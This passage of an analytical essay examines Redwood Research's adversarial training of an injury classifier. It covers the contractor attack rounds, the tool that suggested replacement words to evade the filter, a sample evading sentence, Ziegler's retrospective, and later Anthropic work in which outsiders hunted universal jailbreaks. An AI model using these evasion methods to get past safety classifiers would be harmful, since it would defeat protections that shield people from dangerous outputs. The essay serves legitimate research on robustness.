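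Someone replying from MIRI's side mostly accepted the prediction and gave two reasons. MIRI puts more trust in reasoning about what a very capable AI must be like, so it learns little from an experiment that confirms what it already expected. It also expects such an AI to differ from current models in important ways, so a surprising result may not carry over to such an AI.

Steinhardt disagreed, citing the question of whether larger models do better or worse on inputs unlike their training data. He had expected them to do worse and was wrong. He thought he had learned something about how neural networks generalise, and that the result raised a useful further question about when the trend would reverse.

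Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, didn't see how either answer would have helped with alignment. A very capable AI will, more or less by definition, be good at applying its abilities in new situations, but he worries that its good behaviour won't carry over as well. He added that if an experiment counts as interesting whenever anyone can learn anything from it, he could generate an unlimited number of them.

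Yudkowsky's objection is more serious for Shimi than the ones about stand-ins. Shimi's strategy is supposed to be hard to break because every outcome teaches something relevant, and Yudkowsky denies that relevant results are so easy to get. Yudkowsky is right, and Shimi had argued the same in October, although Steinhardt's example suggests that people are often too confident about which results they could have predicted.

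Yudkowsky was nevertheless somewhat interested in the injury project. He wanted to test the classifier on unfamiliar kinds of material to find out what it had learned in place of "nonviolence". If that went well, researchers might train a model to accept correction from people and watch for small versions of the breakdowns he expected. He thought this could help them understand parts of the real problem, but that nothing like the whole of it would appear until it was almost too late. His experiment would also need a different measurement from Redwood's, because a very low count of missed injuries wouldn't show which concept the classifier was using.

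## What Redwood's own experiment showed

In December 2021, Shimi cited the injury project as an example of success. Redwood had trained the classifier and the filter, he wrote, so it knew it could build that part of the technique. The team published its results in May 2022 and later revised the paper. By September 2022, the team thought much less of what it had achieved.

### Three rounds of attack

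Ziegler and colleagues trained their classifier on snippets of fan fiction, each ending in a sentence that the generator wrote. Injuries are rare in ordinary stories, so the team looked for passages likely to contain one, such as those with the word "sliced" near a weapon and no mention of food. People labelled 166,210 snippets, about 10% of them as injurious, and the team trained a small language model on these labels. This was the baseline classifier. Three rounds of attack followed:

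1. Contractors wrote snippets that described an injury but that the classifier scored as less than 5% likely to be injurious. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples. The team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted and had people label them again, because many no longer described an injury. This gave 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote injurious snippets with the software that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. This gave 4,904 more.

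After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the attacks so far and removed an equal number of ordinary snippets from the training data. All four classifiers therefore had the same amount of training data, so a later one couldn't do better just because it had more. Attacks made up about 11% of the final classifier's data.

The team then made each classifier as strict as it could without noticeably spoiling the stories. The final one rejected any sentence that it scored above 0.18%. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, which matters little in fiction because there is usually another reasonable way to continue. In Filan's AXRP episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (August 2022), Ziegler guessed that a filter couldn't be so strict on a task that needs one particular outcome.

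| Measure (95% interval in brackets) | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| How often readers preferred filtered text to unfiltered (50% means equal quality) | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Harmless snippets refused | 25.5% | 24.5% |
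| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |

### What the numbers can support

The clearest result is that contractors needed about twice as long to beat the final classifier, with or without the tool, and the intervals don't overlap. In the main comparison, the team assigned each contractor a random classifier each day without revealing which one. The final classifier also stopped most of the attacks that had beaten earlier versions, while the attacks that beat it usually beat the earlier versions too. Training on attacks seems to have fixed some old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

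But a doubling is small when the goal was for nobody to find a failure. A contractor with the tool still needed less than half an hour to find one. When the first results came out, one reader objected that he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, and that the first doubling is probably the easiest. The team replied that it had made real progress on defence but more progress on attack.

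Adversarial training had no measurable effect on the classifier's performance on ordinary text. The team collected a fresh test set of 100,033 snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The baseline and final classifiers each missed two, about 0.002% of the whole set or 0.08% of the injurious snippets.

Although the two classifiers tied at two misses each, one could be several times as reliable as the other. If misses happen independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of two is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected count anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2.

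The individual misses make the same point. Both classifiers missed an obscure remark about a past life. Only the baseline missed a line implying that a character called Alex had died, and only the final classifier missed a remark that somebody hadn't looked so good lately. The whole comparison on ordinary text therefore comes down to one snippet in each direction. The researchers considered only the line about Alex clearly injurious. (A misunderstanding with a vendor had removed the "Unsure" option from the test, so labellers had to call such borderline cases one way or the other.)

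If adversarial training had halved the misses, from two per 100,000 snippets to one, the team would have needed, by a rough calculation, more than two million labelled snippets to have a good chance of noticing. Redwood estimated that labelling 30,000 snippets cost about $10,000, so this would have cost around $750,000. That is a good reason to measure how long attacks take, as the team did, but those times only measure how quickly the attackers it hired could succeed.

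The test also shows that most of the reliability came from the baseline classifier and its strict threshold rather than from adversarial training. Without a filter, about 2.4% of the generator's sentences were injurious. The baseline classifier, which had not been trained on any attacks, reduced this to an estimated 0.003% with its strict threshold. The estimate for the final classifier, after adversarial training, was 0.002%, a difference well within the margin of error.

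### The retrospective

In September 2022 Ziegler, under his forum name dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had fallen well short of its goal.

After the paper came out, Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, attacked the classifier with the rewriting tool and found a failure in about 40 minutes. In his example, two characters are talking quietly about a garden when the story continues, "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious, so the filter would have let it through.

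The contractors had mostly found subtler failures. A typical one only hinted that somebody's throat had been slit the day before. A researcher who rated ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had beaten, had found those on the later classifiers somewhat less severe. Thomas's example suggests that this drop in severity partly reflected how the contractors worked, and not only that the worst failures were disappearing.

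Ziegler also said the tone of the team's first report had been "too positive" and that he regretted the misleading impression it gave. Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed this in their January 2026 podcast. Shlegeris said he wasn't closely involved in the presentation, but recalled that Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff and felt pressure to look strong and competent. He now thinks Redwood should have held itself to very high standards of accuracy and attracted the people who value them.

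He also recalled that in late 2021 Redwood decided the project had gone pretty well, and started a second line of research partly for that reason. He now calls that judgment perhaps a little premature. Shimi published his post around the same time, after talking to Shlegeris, so it isn't surprising that he presented the project as a success.

### A failure that didn't reveal the difficulty

Redwood's result fits neither outcome Shimi expected. The team hadn't solved its simplified problem, but Ziegler didn't think it had demonstrated a negative result either, because the team's training choices could explain the failure.

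In a quick follow-up experiment, the team tested whether its classifiers had learned from the tool-assisted attacks. It set aside the strict threshold and checked whether a classifier rated each held-out attack as more likely injurious than not. The classifier rated over 99% of them as harmless, although about two thirds described injuries. The team concluded that its models were too small to learn much from roughly 6,000 human-written attacks.

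If a model barely learns from its failures, the experiment can't show whether learning from failures makes a model safe. The project is still some evidence that robustness doesn't come easily. Ziegler said we shouldn't expect to achieve it in a challenging setting while making lots of mistakes. He thought the results were little evidence about what a better-run project could achieve on a more tractable task.

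A team therefore has to rule out bad execution and poor stand-ins before concluding that a failure reflects a core difficulty. Redwood could have used the first few hundred attacks to check whether its classifier was learning from them at all. If it wasn't, Redwood could have used a larger model or collected different data before paying for thousands more attacks.

Ziegler said that the team had learned a lot about running this kind of project, but that the project had produced much less progress on alignment than they had hoped.

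### Three repairs

Ziegler proposed three main changes, which he labelled informed speculation.

The first was to train on the worst failures. Redwood had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. They made the injuries barely noticeable, because that was the easiest way. Ziegler didn't blame them. The team could instead have rewarded the most blatant injury that got past the classifier, which is closer to what the team was worried about.

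He also wanted to update the model much more often. The team had retrained it only once while contractors were using the final version of the tool, so a contractor who found a trick could keep using it. With many small rounds of retraining, the classifier might have learned each trick quickly, and contractors might have had to find new ones.

Attack times doubled, but Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' attacks and flag similar text. If so, it would be harder to beat with the same kind of attack but no more reliable elsewhere. The gain was similar without the tool, which is some evidence that the classifier hadn't just learned to spot the tool's suggested words. However, its training data also included attacks written without the tool, so this isn't an independent check.

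The third change was to choose a task on which a model needs competence to cause harm and can't do so just by misreading a sentence. A larger injury classifier would have understood more and scored better, but the team would have learned little about alignment from it. Ziegler suggested counting only injuries that the new sentence describes vividly, and training the generator to avoid them. A model too weak to describe an injury would then almost never fail, and a model that did fail would probably understand enough to learn to avoid such descriptions.

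In his interview with Filan, Ziegler added that the team should have defined the true catastrophe narrowly and then trained the model to avoid a wider set of cases around it. A mistake on a borderline case would then fall inside a safety margin. Redwood counted borderline cases as failures in the test too, so its classifier had no margin.

When a reader asked why Redwood didn't make these changes and continue, Ziegler replied that it would basically mean starting again from scratch. The team instead moved to simpler tasks that a program could check automatically. Shimi reasonably expected the next iteration to correct a badly chosen simplification, but here the correction would have meant giving up most of a year's work.

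### The distilled model

Redwood's reports don't support Shimi's statement that the lab had trained a distilled version of the filtered generator. Distillation was still a plan when Redwood described the project in September 2021. In August 2022, Ziegler told Filan that for the paper "we didn't actually fine-tune the generator".

The team had looked into distillation before playing it down in May 2022, and found that it would have to invent special reinforcement-learning methods to make the generator reliable enough on its own. It also thought of a less demanding solution, building the classifier into the generator as an extra output, so that checking each sentence would take almost no extra compute.

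Perhaps Redwood had trained a preliminary version that it never reported, or perhaps Shimi mistook a plan for a result. This matters to his argument because he used the distilled model as evidence that the team had practised building part of the technique. Four months after the team played down the distillation stage, Ziegler's third repair made a fine-tuned generator the main product again. The team had apparently skipped the part it later thought would have made the experiment more relevant.

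### Execution or choice of problem?

Jacob Steinhardt later defended the project against a public critique of Redwood. The critics had called the project's failure wholly unsurprising, because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying and failing to make models robust to attack. Steinhardt replied that you can say this about any ambitious project once it has failed. He thought Redwood had picked an interesting problem but executed the project badly, and could have realised much sooner that its particular methods wouldn't work.

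He also thought Redwood had taken on two ambitious goals at once. It wanted a model that never failed on any input, whereas most academic work allows only small changes to an input. It also wanted a definition of failure that only people could apply. Redwood cared mainly about the first goal and, as Steinhardt remembered it, had included the second somewhat arbitrarily. He would have started with the simplest task that tested the first.

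Steinhardt advised Redwood on the simpler tasks that came next, so he wasn't a neutral observer. The team worked on those tasks for several months, made less progress than it wanted, and then stopped. Steinhardt thought one or two months should have been enough to decide to stop. Part of the delay came from the team's unfamiliarity with earlier research. It once spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a version of a standard problem.

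I mostly agree with him, but his division between problem and execution hides what matters most for Shimi's recipe. Redwood may have chosen a suitable technique, but it chose its task and stand-ins poorly, and Shimi's second step is supposed to get those right. The team had a reason to rely on human judgment of failures, which Ziegler had defended as realistic, but doing so made each round of the experiment slow and expensive before anyone knew whether the basic method worked.

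In the podcast, Shlegeris said that the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly". He wished Redwood had assumed its first machine-learning project would be poor and started with one that took a month and produced something tangible. These later statements were not replies to Shimi, but Shlegeris's advice would improve the recipe, because if you learn from a project mainly when it goes wrong, it should take little time and effort.

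### Classifiers since then

Large AI companies now use classifiers much like Redwood's to stop chatbots from giving dangerous help. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained the filters on synthetic examples and automatically generated attacks, then paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on most of a set of forbidden questions. These outsiders mainly tested the filters, whereas Redwood's human attackers also supplied much of the training data.

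Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested improved versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. People spent over 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, but this took substantial effort and automated tools.

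These figures aren't directly comparable with Redwood's. A single bad sentence counted as a failure in the injury project, while a universal jailbreak has to work repeatedly and produce detailed answers. Redwood's attackers could also watch the classifier's score change as they edited, which a company wouldn't normally allow. Even so, the later work makes it much less likely that Redwood had run into a basic obstacle to filtering by classifier. A team that followed Shimi's rule and read the 2022 failure as a core difficulty would probably have been wrong.

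Small counts are still a problem. Cunningham and colleagues found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against an older system, and 2 in 226,000 against one of its replacements. The new rate is less than half the old one, but it rests on two events, like the result of Redwood's test. With the same Poisson range, the new system's true rate could be as high as the old one's. The time attackers needed is additional evidence. The four universal jailbreaks of the older system took an average of 27 hours each, and the only one for the replacement took 100.

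Redwood seems to have contributed little to this progress. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, who worked on Anthropic's classifiers, whether the injury paper had helped, and Perez said it hadn't had much influence. Greenblatt noted that developers now rely much more on language models to generate attacks, and that their tools for human attackers are, if anything, less sophisticated than Redwood's. This is disappointing for Shimi's argument about practical skill, because the people who later built such a system largely did without the experience Redwood's staff had gained.

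The suspicion about telltale signs has held up better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern from alignment training at Anthropic. Training a model directly on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which looks quite different from the test, did improve its results on the audits.

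The classifier failed against an attack by Thomas, who wasn't one of the contractors whose habits it had learned. This attack was the closest Redwood came to a separate audit. A team repeating the experiment could plan such an audit by keeping one group's attacks out of the training data from the start and measuring robustness only against that group.
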